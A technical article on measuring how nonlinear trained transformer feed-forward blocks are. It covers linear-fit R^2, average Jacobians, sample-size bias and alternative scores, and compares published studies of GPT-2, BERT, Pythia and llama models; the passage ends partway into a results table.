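# How Nonlinear Trained Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Are, and How to Measure It

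## Feed-forward blocks and what it means to call one linear

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the final vectors. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between token vectors. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP or FFN, transforms each token's vector on its own, using the same weights at every position. It is a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation function between the two layers.

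Most accounts of transformers take that activation function to be essential. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) and *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) test this assumption on trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both are preprints by independent researchers, and the models are small by current standards.

Their measurements bear on an older dispute about what these blocks do. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes a block as a memory, in which the input weights are keys that match patterns in the text and the output weights are the values retrieved. The rival view is that a block is a general nonlinear computer, whose neurons jointly compute new functions of the input that no table of stored patterns and answers would describe.

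### The block inside a transformer layer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for the running vector that each token has. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. With $r$ for this vector and $d$ for its length, a layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, computes

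$$r' = r + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(r)), \qquad r'' = r' + \text{FF}(\text{LN}(r')).$$

Attn also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. The arrangement varies between models. The original transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), normalises after each addition instead of before each block. The Pythia models, which appear in both of the 2026 studies, run attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so the feed-forward input does not include the attention output from the same layer.

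Normalisation is nonlinear, since doubling $r'$ leaves $\text{LN}(r')$ practically unchanged. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a linear map up to a scaling factor that differs from vector to vector. Balogh collects the block's inputs after normalisation and its outputs before the addition, so a block that counts as linear on this measurement is linear in the normalised vector, but not necessarily in the residual stream.

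Write $x$ for the normalised vector that enters the block. The standard block is

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ stretches $x$ to a wider vector, usually of length $4d$ (from 512 to 2,048 in the model of Vaswani and colleagues). The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to length $d$. Each of the $4d$ coordinates in the middle is a hidden neuron. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the same formula reads

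$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4d} \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\,v_i + b_{\text{out}},$$

so each neuron computes one number from the input and adds that multiple of its own output vector. The original activation function was ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

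The two matrices hold $4d^2$ numbers each and the constants another $5d$, for a total of $8d^2 + 5d$ parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, with $d = 768$, that is 4,722,432 per block. Attention has about $4d^2$ parameters, as Geva and colleagues note, so feed-forward blocks account for roughly two thirds of a layer's parameters.

Most recent models use a gated block instead. Its hidden values are products of two projections of the input:

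$$\text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU, also known as Swish, is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, a curve much like GELU. This version is called SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020) proposed it and several other variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A gated block has three matrices, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the parameter count near $8d^2$. But llama-160m, a small open model that Whipp measured, keeps the hidden width at $4d$, so each block has $12d^2$ parameters, about 7.1 million.

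### Why the formula does not settle the matter

Take the activation function out of the standard block and multiply through:

$$W_{\text{out}}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} = (W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})\,x + (W_{\text{out}}b_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{out}}).$$

Without its activation function, a standard block multiplies its input by a single $d \times d$ matrix, $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, and adds a constant vector. This is an affine map, though the literature on these blocks usually calls it "linear". The wider hidden layer then adds no expressive power, and in GPT-2 590,592 parameters could compute the same function as the block's 4.7 million. A gated block is still nonlinear without its SiLU, because its hidden values are products of two linear functions of $x$. Leaving constants aside, doubling the input quadruples the output. Shazeer calls this a bilinear layer.

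A standard block can be close to linear even with its activation function in place, because a neuron's behaviour depends on its inputs. Consider one ReLU neuron with a single input number, $\max(0, x + b)$, and suppose that over real text $x$ always lies between −5 and 5. With $b = 10$ the neuron is always on and returns $x + 10$, a straight line. With $b = -10$ it is always off and returns zero. The bend falls within the range of the data only when $b$ is between −5 and 5. If each neuron in a ReLU block were either always on or always off over all real inputs, the block would equal one linear map exactly. The same holds approximately for GELU. Balogh describes GELU as nearly linear above 1 and below −3, but the threshold of 1 is somewhat low, because GELU(1) is 0.84 and the curve comes close to the straight line only at about 2, where its value is 1.95.

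At least some models have many neurons that are always off. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, Meta's family of ReLU models. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, over 70% of the neurons never activated. All such "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues concede that some of them may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

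The evidence for newer models is mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests the SiLU function as a possible reason. *Aurora* (2026), by its own criteria, counted roughly 28% of the neurons in the first feed-forward block of the open model Laguna-XS.2 as dead. In Rnj-1, another open model, it found many dead neurons in the early layers but under 0.1% per layer beyond the tenth. *VISIT* (2023) found the opposite case, neurons active on every example, while browsing GPT-2 medium's activations, but gives no systematic count.

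A layer can have many dead neurons and still be nonlinear. In the same early layers of OPT, many of the live neurons activate almost exclusively for one word and its variants, which makes them highly nonlinear. A layer whose neurons switch can also be linear, because their nonlinearities can cancel. For example, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ both switch at zero, but the first minus the second is $x$.

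In a gated block, even a neuron that is always on may not be linear. SiLU is close to the identity for large positive inputs, so the hidden value is close to a product of two projections, which is quadratic. Such a neuron acts linearly only if one of its two factors hardly varies. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plotted neurons of Gemma 3 4B and found that strong activations nearly always come with a positive gate, while the other factor is positive about as often as negative.

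The formula does not determine how linear a trained block is, so one has to measure it. The clearest evidence is Whipp's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, number of layers and GELU activation. A single linear map accounts for 95% of the variance in the output of GPT-2's second block, but 45% in Pythia's.

### Four questions about a trained block

Those percentages answer one particular question, namely how well one linear map fits the block over real text. Whipp splits the block into two parts,

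$$\text{FF}(x) = W^*x + b^* + \rho(x),$$

where $W^*$ and $b^*$ come from a least-squares fit to recorded inputs and outputs, and $\rho$ is the nonlinear remainder. The score is $R^2$, the share of variance that the linear part predicts on tokens held out from the fit. Suppose one output coordinate takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four held-out tokens. Their mean is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the linear map predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8, its squared errors add up to 2, and $R^2 = 1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. Always guessing the mean would score 0. A map can do worse than that on new tokens, and then $R^2$ is negative. Whipp met this in TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters, where the median output coordinate scored −0.02 in one block and −0.21 in another. For the block as a whole the squares run over all coordinates together, so a few coordinates with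 large variance can dominate the result.

A high $R^2$ leaves open how much the block's local behaviour changes from input to input. The Jacobian describes that behaviour: it is the matrix of derivatives, and it gives the response of the output to a small nudge of the input at one point. For the standard block it is

$$J(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{in}}.$$

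The Jacobian $J$ of a linear map is the same everywhere. With ReLU, each $\sigma'$ is 0 or 1, so $J$ depends only on which neurons are active. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of 4,096 neurons in a 16-layer ReLU model, so different inputs can select different matrices. A function can be close to linear overall even when its local slope varies widely. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line, and a linear fit reaches an $R^2$ above 0.999 for $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, but the slope of $f$ varies between 0 and 2.

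Another measure is the effect on the model's predictions when the block is replaced by its linear map. This is usually reported as a change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 at four positions, the average loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that always spread its probability evenly over four candidates. Lower perplexity is better. A rise in perplexity is hard to interpret without the starting value, and of the two 2026 studies, Whipp reports the rise in points while Balogh reports it as a percentage.

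A linear map can fit a block closely and still raise perplexity sharply when it replaces the block. In llama-160m, the linear map for the first block has an $R^2$ of 0.96, but substituting it raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117. The map for GPT-2's first block fits worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.79, yet substituting it raised perplexity by only 2.6 points. $R^2$ weights each error by its size, whereas the rest of the model may depend heavily on a small part of the block's output.

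Perplexity can also be used to compare models trained from the start with different blocks, which is a different test from removing the nonlinearity after training. Shazeer trained otherwise matched models to fill in missing stretches of text. The reported figures come to perplexities of about 5.35 with ReLU blocks, 5.13 with SwiGLU and 5.20 with bilinear blocks, whose only nonlinearity is a product. These are single full-length runs, but the gap between bilinear and ReLU is several times the spread Shazeer saw between repeated shorter runs, so a product seems able to replace the activation function.

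Two blocks with the same $R^2$ of 0.7 could have nonlinear remainders that are very different kinds of function. One remainder might consist of jumps, as with the OPT neurons that respond to forms of a single word such as "weather", and another might consist of smooth products. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). For 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, a degree-2 polynomial in the sine and cosine of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the activation. Whipp tests for products in language models by adding a small bilinear term to the fitted linear map and measuring how much $R^2$ rises. If it hardly rises, that is evidence against a remainder made of a few simple products, but the method doesn't test for products of three or more features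 or for thresholds.

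## Fitting the best linear map to a trained block

Fitting and scoring a linear map on real text doesn't take much hardware. Whipp's code is designed for a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory, and Balogh ran everything on ordinary processors. Interpreting the score is harder, because a low score can come from the block itself, the fitting method or too little data.

### Recording, solving and scoring

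The model's weights stay frozen while text runs through it. A piece of code called a hook copies the vector $x$ that enters the chosen block and the vector $y = g(x)$ that leaves it, giving one pair per token. Whipp recorded 15,000 to 30,000 pairs per block from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, split into 128-token stretches. Balogh used 10,000 tokens from the larger WikiText-103. If the output were recorded after being added to the residual stream, the target would include the residual stream vector itself, and that alone would raise the score.

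Whipp keeps the last 20% of the pairs for testing. On the rest, least squares finds the matrix $W$ and the constant vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - Wx_i - b\rVert^2.$$

To solve this, subtract the mean input $\bar x$ and the mean output $\bar y$, and stack the centred vectors as the rows of two tables, $X_c$ and $Y_c$. The solution is then

$$W^{*\top} = (X_c^\top X_c)^{-1}X_c^\top Y_c, \qquad b^* = \bar y - W^*\bar x.$$

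This is the closed-form fit. It involves no learning rate, no random starting point and no decision about when to stop.

Balogh adds a ridge penalty, which charges $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and so discourages very large coefficients. The computation uses the singular value decomposition $X_c = USV^\top$, which breaks the inputs into perpendicular directions with sizes $s_j$:

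$$W^{*\top} = V\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}\right)U^\top Y_c.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain least squares. A positive $\lambda$ multiplies the coefficient along direction $j$ by $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$. Balogh set $\lambda = 0.01$. With 10,000 rows, this penalty halves a coefficient only where the input variance is about one millionth, so it mostly prevents numerical problems and hardly changes the fit along directions with much larger variance.

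Pooled over all output coordinates, the held-out score is

$$R^2_{\text{lin}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - W^*x_i - b^*\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where both sums run over held-out tokens and $\bar y$ is now their mean. Whipp calls this number the block's linear recoverability.

With a least-squares fit, the nonlinear remainder $\rho(x) = g(x) - W^*x - b^*$ averages zero over the fitted data and is uncorrelated with every input coordinate, since any leftover correlation would allow a better $W$. The variance of the output is therefore the variance of the linear part plus the variance of the remainder. Although no linear map can predict the remainder from $x$ on this data, the remainder is not independent of $x$. It is a function of $x$ and can be computed exactly from $x$, the block's weights, and the fitted map.

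### Why the best slope is an average derivative

For Gaussian inputs there is a simple formula for $W^*$. Take one input $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and a function $f$. The least-squares slope is then $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]$. The normal density $p(x)$ satisfies $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x f(x)] = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)].$$

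For Gaussian input, the best slope is the average derivative. Statisticians know this identity as Stein's lemma. Signal engineers came to it through Bussgang's theorem of 1952, which they use to describe a distorting amplifier's output as a scaled copy of the input plus distortion uncorrelated with it. Demir and Björnson (2020) give both derivations in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* and point out that the decomposition named after Bussgang does not appear explicitly in his original report.

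The same argument works for a whole block. Let $y_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$ be the number that enters the activation function of hidden neuron $i$. If $x$ is Gaussian, any input coordinate splits into a multiple of $y_i$ and a part independent of $y_i$, and only the first of these can correlate with $\sigma(y_i)$. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, this gives

$$\text{Cov}[\sigma(y_i), x] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(y_i)]\,w_i^\top\Sigma.$$

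The general least-squares solution is $W^* = \text{Cov}[g(x),x]\,\Sigma^{-1}$. Adding up the neurons, $\Sigma$ cancels:

$$W^* = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})]\big)\,W_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}[J(x)].$$

The best linear map is the average of the block's Jacobians. For ReLU, this map multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active.

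Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use this to compute the linear map from only the weights and a mean and covariance for the inputs. Their formulas cover ReLU, GELU and gated blocks, and also give quadratic approximations. They tested the method on a small ReLU network trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits, modelling the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit. The network relied on input directions that the linear map identified. Removing the four directions with the most weight in the map from every image reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to close to chance, though a person could still read the digits.

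The method suits MNIST because samples from such a mixture are hard for people to tell from real digits. The vectors inside a language model may not fit such a mixture as well. Demir and Björnson note that when inputs are not Gaussian, one can still split the output into a linear part and an uncorrelated remainder, but the simple gain per neuron no longer holds in general. For example, suppose $x$ is −1 with probability 0.75 and 3 with probability 0.25, and passes through $\max(0,x)$. The average derivative is 0.25, but the best line runs through $(-1, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$, so its slope is 0.75. Whipp and Balogh avoid the problem by fitting the map to recorded vectors, though this requires enough of them.

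### One activation function, almost any score

The formula makes it easy to work out how linear a single neuron is. Take $\max(0, x+b)$ with $x$ standard normal. The neuron is active with probability $\Phi(b)$, so that is the best slope, and the linear part has variance $\Phi(b)^2$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the variance of the output is

$$(1+b^2)\,\Phi(b) + b\,\varphi(b) - \big(b\,\Phi(b)+\varphi(b)\big)^2,$$

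and $R^2$ is the ratio of the two variances.

| Constant $b$ | Share of inputs with the neuron active | Variance of the output | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.159 | 0.068 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.751 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.99 |

All five neurons use the same activation function, and their scores range from almost nothing to almost perfect.

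The output weights also matter, because changing the sign of one can take a pair of neurons from fully linear to not linear at all. The neurons $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ each score 0.73 alone. Their difference is $x$, which is linear, but their sum is $|x|$, which scores 0 because its average derivative is zero.

In the dispute over memories, a high $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ is weak evidence against stored patterns, because a neuron that responds to few inputs has little effect on the score unless its output vector is very long. A neuron with $b=-2$ responds to about one input in forty, as a key that matches a rare pattern might, but its output has only about 1/170 of the variance of the neuron with $b=2$ (see the variance column). If a block consists of these two neurons, with independent inputs and perpendicular output vectors of equal length, its $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.99.

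How linear the products in a gated block look depends on the average input. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two factors of a product, independent with variance 1. If both have mean 0, the best linear prediction of $uv$ is a constant, and $R^2$ is 0. If $u$ has mean 3 instead, the product is the linear term $3v$ plus the residual $(u-3)v$, with variances 9 and 1, so $R^2$ is 0.9.

### When gradient descent stops early

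The closed-form linear map for GPT-2's second block has an $R^2$ of 0.95. Most people would instead train a linear layer to approximate the block, but Whipp found that this reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. Since the block is the same in both cases, the gap comes from the fitting method.

Plain gradient descent on squared error fits the map slowly because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. The condition number of the input covariance is the variance along the widest direction divided by the variance along the narrowest, and Whipp puts it near $3\times10^7$ for GPT-2. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction with variance $\lambda_j$ by $1-\eta\lambda_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the error along the widest direction grows. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, after 3,000 steps, 37% of the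 error remains along a direction with 1/3,000 of the largest variance, and 99.99% remains along the narrowest direction.

Whipp's linear layer took about 50,000 steps to converge. That is a lot, but far fewer than $3\times10^7$, so the narrowest directions presumably contribute little to the output.

Whipp links the bad conditioning to outlier features, which are single coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Many transformers have them. In the output of GPT-2's block, one coordinate has about 100 times the median variance.

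An unconverged linear fit is most misleading when it serves as the baseline for another model. Whipp trained a linear layer alongside a version with a few added product terms, which happened to reach the ceiling within about 3,000 steps. If both had been stopped there, the product terms would have appeared to raise $R^2$ by about 0.7, but their gain over the closed-form linear map is 0.002.

Exact solutions can also lose accuracy to rounding. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven decimal digits, and inverting a covariance matrix with a condition number of $3\times10^7$ can lose all of them. The singular values of $X_c$ are, up to scale, the square roots of the covariance's eigenvalues, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest is only about 5,500. This is a good reason to work from the singular value decomposition of the inputs, as Balogh does, instead of forming and inverting $X_c^\top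 X_c$.

### Too few tokens make a block look nonlinear

A linear map from 2,048 inputs to one output has 2,049 coefficients, counting the constant. Fitted to a few thousand rows, those coefficients also fit accidents of the sample, and they make the predictions worse on new text. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the size of the effect. With $n$ independent rows, $p$ Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on new data exceeds that of the best possible map by

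$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

If an output coordinate has no linear signal, the best linear map predicts its mean and scores 0. The fitted map scores lower, at about $-p/(n-p-1)$. The following values are calculated from this formula, counting the constant as one of the $p$ inputs.

| Setting | Inputs $p$ | Rows fitted $n$ | Score of a coordinate with no linear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Whipp's smaller sample | 769 | 12,000 | −0.07 |
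| TinyLlama, smaller sample | 2,049 | 12,000 | −0.21 |
| TinyLlama, larger sample | 2,049 | 24,000 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Balogh's sample | 1,025 | 10,000 | −0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Balogh's sample | 2,561 | 10,000 | −0.34 |

The row counts for Whipp are 12,000 and 24,000, which are 80% of 15,000 and 30,000. The same meaningless TinyLlama coordinate would score about +0.17 with the smaller sample if it were scored on the rows used for fitting, so the test tokens have to be separate.

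These figures change how one should read TinyLlama's median of −0.21, which comes from the deeper of the two blocks. Whipp concludes that a gated block of this size strongly resists a linear fit. But −0.21 is exactly what 12,000 rows would produce for a coordinate with no linear signal, so the negative sign is a symptom of too little data. The scores for the whole blocks, 0.04 to 0.07, are probably too low as well. If a block's true score is $R$, the expected measured score is roughly

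$$R - (1-R)\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

Working backwards from the range 0.04–0.07 gives a value between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on how many rows were used in the fit. At those values, the blocks would still be far from linear. Whipp treats TinyLlama as "directional only", and that caution seems right.

Because of the factor $1-R$, the effect nearly vanishes for a linear block and is largest where the score is already low. It also grows with width when the number of tokens is fixed. Balogh fitted every model on 10,000 tokens, with widths ranging from 1,024 coordinates in GPT-2 Medium to 2,560 in Pythia-2.8B. The extra error is about 11% of the nonlinear remainder's variance for GPT-2 Medium and 34% for Pythia-2.8B. Some of the apparent difference between these models may therefore come from the fitting, and the linear maps for Pythia-2.8B are noticeably worse than the best ones available.

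The formula assumes that the remainder is independent noise, which it is not, so all these corrections are approximate. They are more likely to be too small than too large. Mourtada proves that for noise of constant variance, the extra error is at least $\sigma^2 p/(n-p+1)$ for any distribution of inputs. This bound is almost the Gaussian value, so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest case. Neighbouring tokens in a text also resemble each other, so 12,000 of them carry less information than 12,000 independent rows.

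Sample size does not explain every unstable score. GPT-2's eleventh block scored 0.67 in Whipp's survey of all blocks and 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, though the formula predicts a difference of about 0.01. When Whipp cut the recorded text into five consecutive parts and tested on each in turn, the same block averaged 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between parts. Whipp attributes the difference between 0.67 and 0.74 to which text was sampled, which may also explain the 0.43. Possibly a few tokens with very large outputs make up much of the variance, so the score depends on where they fall. The average standard deviation over the 36 blocks surveyed was 0.024, so most are steadier than this one. Still, a single score for a single block is better read to one decimal place than to two.

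### When a few coordinates carry the score

$R^2_{\text{lin}}$ pools all output coordinates. If coordinate $k$ has variance $v_k$ and its own score $R^2_k$, then

$$R^2_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\sum_k v_k R^2_k}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

Suppose a block has three outputs with variances 98, 1 and 1, and the linear map predicts the first perfectly and the other two with an $R^2$ of 0.1 each. The pooled score is 0.98, although two of the three outputs are mostly nonlinear.

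Whipp therefore also reports per-feature $R^2$, which scores each output coordinate separately, and summarises it by the median. In the example, the median is 0.1. In a real block, GPT-2's second, the pooled score is 0.95 and the median is 0.26. For the two scores to differ this much, the well-predicted coordinates must hold roughly 93% of the variance. The outlier coordinate that Whipp mentions can't account for this alone, because at 100 times the median variance it would hold only about 12% of the total if the other 767 coordinates were all near the median. Presumably there are several high-variance coordinates.

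If those coordinates rise and fall together, the linear map needs very few directions to predict them. Effective rank measures how many it needs. A matrix of rank $k$ can only output combinations of $k$ fixed vectors, and reduced-rank regression finds the rank-$k$ map with the smallest squared error. One way to compute this map is to fit the full least-squares map, find the $k$ directions in which its predictions vary most, and project its outputs onto them. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ at which the rank-$k$ map reaches 90% of the full map's $R^2$. It is 1 in the three-output example and also 1, out of a possible 768, for GPT-2's second block.

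Whipp advises against reading the rank off the singular values of $W^*$, because outlier features dominate the scale of the weights. A large weight can also belong to an input direction that hardly varies, so that it adds almost nothing to the output. Effective rank avoids this problem, but it has the same bias towards high-variance outputs as $R^2_{\text{lin}}$, so the per-feature median is still worth reporting beside it. Effective rank is also relative to the full fit, so a map that predicts almost nothing can have any effective rank.

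### Scores based on angles and on distributions

An earlier measure uses angles instead of squared errors. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, trained a linear layer to imitate each component of BERT, Google's language model of 2018, and took the average cosine between true and predicted outputs,

$$\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\cos(y, \hat y)].$$

A value of 1 means that every prediction points in exactly the right direction. But the vectors inside a transformer tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, and in a narrow cone even a careless prediction has a high cosine. So Zhao and colleagues estimate the average cosine $C$ between the outputs for random pairs of tokens, and report

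$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\gamma - C}{1 - C}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $C = 0.5$ the corrected score is 0.6.

They checked the uncorrected score on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 768 ReLU neurons. Stronger regularisation keeps weights small, which should make the layer behave more linearly, and the score rose steadily as regularisation increased. When they removed the ReLU, the score was 1 at every regularisation strength. These results support using the score to rank layers by linearity, at least in a small network.

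The correction for anisotropy is too small, though. A predictor that ignores its input and always returns the average direction of the outputs has an expected cosine of $\sqrt C$, which is larger than $C$. At $C = 0.5$ that is 0.71, and after the correction this predictor still scores 0.41. With $R^2$, a constant prediction scores zero. The error may be modest for BERT, because Zhao and colleagues found that the cone is relatively wide for real tokens, excluding padding.

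They also trained their linear layers by gradient descent, with three passes over about 39,000 examples in batches of 64, or roughly 1,800 steps. They used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. This helps when individual coordinates are badly scaled, but it helps less when the narrow directions are mixtures of coordinates. Given Whipp's experience with GPT-2, some of BERT's apparent nonlinearity could be due to unfinished training.

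Cosine and $R^2$ can rank the same blocks in opposite order, so which block counts as "more linear" depends on the measure. Whipp computed both, without correcting for anisotropy, in the run with the larger sample. GPT-2's second block had an $R^2$ of 0.95 and an average cosine of 0.65, while the eleventh had an $R^2$ of 0.74 and an average cosine of 0.85. The rankings can differ because the average cosine weights every token equally, regardless of the length of its output vector, while $R^2$ gives most weight to tokens whose outputs lie far from the mean.

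Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, take a different approach based on optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. They apply it to activation functions in vision models. Let $X$ be the values entering an activation function and $Y$ the values leaving it. Their method finds the affine map $T$ that gives $X$ the same mean and covariance as $Y$ at the least transport cost, and then measures how far the distribution of $T(X)$ still is from that of $Y$. The distance $W_2$ is the root of the smallest average squared distance over all ways of pairing the points of one distribution with those of the other. The affinity score is

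$$\rho_{\text{aff}} = 1 - \frac{W_2(T(X), Y)}{\sqrt{2\,\text{Tr}\,\text{Cov}(Y)}}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is meant to indicate a linear function. Bouniot and colleagues found that the score for ReLU depends on its input range, which agrees with the single-neuron calculation above.

They argue against $R^2$ on the grounds that it has no lower bound and that it correlates poorly with their own score. The average correlation was 0.14 over eight families of vision models, ranging from −0.48 for ResNets to 0.85 for DenseNets. The missing lower bound is not much of a defect, since a negative $R^2$ on held-out data is a useful warning of too few rows. As for the correlation, it cannot come from the basic case of one increasing function of one input. There the cheapest pairing matches each input with its own output, and a short calculation gives

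$$\rho_{\text{aff}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{R^2}}.$$

The ReLU neurons with $b$ at −2, 0 and 2 would have affinity scores of 0.16, 0.62 and 0.95, in the same order as their $R^2$. So the disagreement between the two measures must come from handling many coordinates together, activation functions that are not increasing everywhere, or details of estimation.

The affinity score seems a poor choice for whole feed-forward blocks, because it compares distributions without tracking which output belongs to which input. Suppose a function leaves a standard normal $x$ unchanged when $|x| < 1.54$ and flips its sign otherwise. The output is also standard normal, so the affinity score is 1, yet $R^2$ is practically 0. The score can also fall below 1 for a linear function. For example, rotating points spread evenly over a square by 45 degrees is linear, so $R^2$ is 1. But the rotation does not change the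 covariance, so $T$ leaves the square unchanged, and the score falls below 1 because the original square does not match the rotated one. The proof that a linear function scores 1 requires its matrix to be symmetric and positive definite, and there is no reason to expect this of a trained block's $W^*$.

The affinity score also needs enough data. The estimated covariance is unreliable when there are fewer rows than coordinates, so Bouniot and colleagues stabilise it by shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

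The table sets out what each measure leaves out, apart from the effect on the model's predictions, which none of them registers.

| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ | Predicted and true outputs, all coordinates pooled | Coordinates with little variance; neurons that are rarely active |
| Median per-feature $R^2$ | Predicted and true values of each coordinate | How large each coordinate is; whether coordinates move together |
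| Effective rank | The full linear map and maps of lower rank | How well the full map fits; coordinates with little variance |
| Average Jacobian, as in Belrose and Rigg | The block and a line, under an assumed Gaussian input | Any way in which real inputs are not Gaussian |
| Cosine score of Zhao and colleagues | Directions of predicted and true outputs | The length of the outputs; part of what a constant prediction achieves |
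| Affinity score of Bouniot and colleagues | Distributions of transformed inputs and outputs | Which output belongs to which input |

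## How linear the measured blocks are

Zhao and colleagues made the first block-by-block measurements of linearity, computing their corrected cosine score for each of the 12 feed-forward blocks in BERT-base. The blocks became less linear over the first three layers, stayed roughly level until about the tenth, and became more linear again towards the output. Because each score comes from a briefly trained approximation, the scores are better evidence of how the layers rank than of how linear any one of them is.

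Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, used exact least squares to fit a linear map to each feed-forward block of the same model, BERT. They wanted to write BERT's output as a sum of separate contributions, but the blocks' activation function was an obstacle, so they checked whether the trained blocks might be linear after all. They fitted the maps on almost 900,000 tokens from 10,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings. Depending on the layer, the maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained (an $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.7), and they concluded that BERT makes real use of the nonlinearity.

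Mickus and colleagues mention no held-out data, but with 769 coefficients per output and 900,000 rows, overfitting inflates the score by less than 0.001. Their figure is harder to compare with later work because they z-scaled the inputs and outputs before fitting. If they standardised each coordinate over all tokens, every coordinate counts equally and the figure is an average per-feature $R^2$. But they also use "z-scaling" for what layer normalisation does to a single vector, and if they meant that here, coordinates with high variance keep their extra weight.

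### Thirty-six blocks in three small models

The most complete set of scores comes from Whipp's survey of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Each model has 12 blocks and a width of 768. Whipp numbers the blocks from 0, so GPT-2's second and eleventh blocks are blocks 1 and 10.

| Block | GPT-2 (GELU) | Pythia-160m (GELU) | llama-160m (SwiGLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
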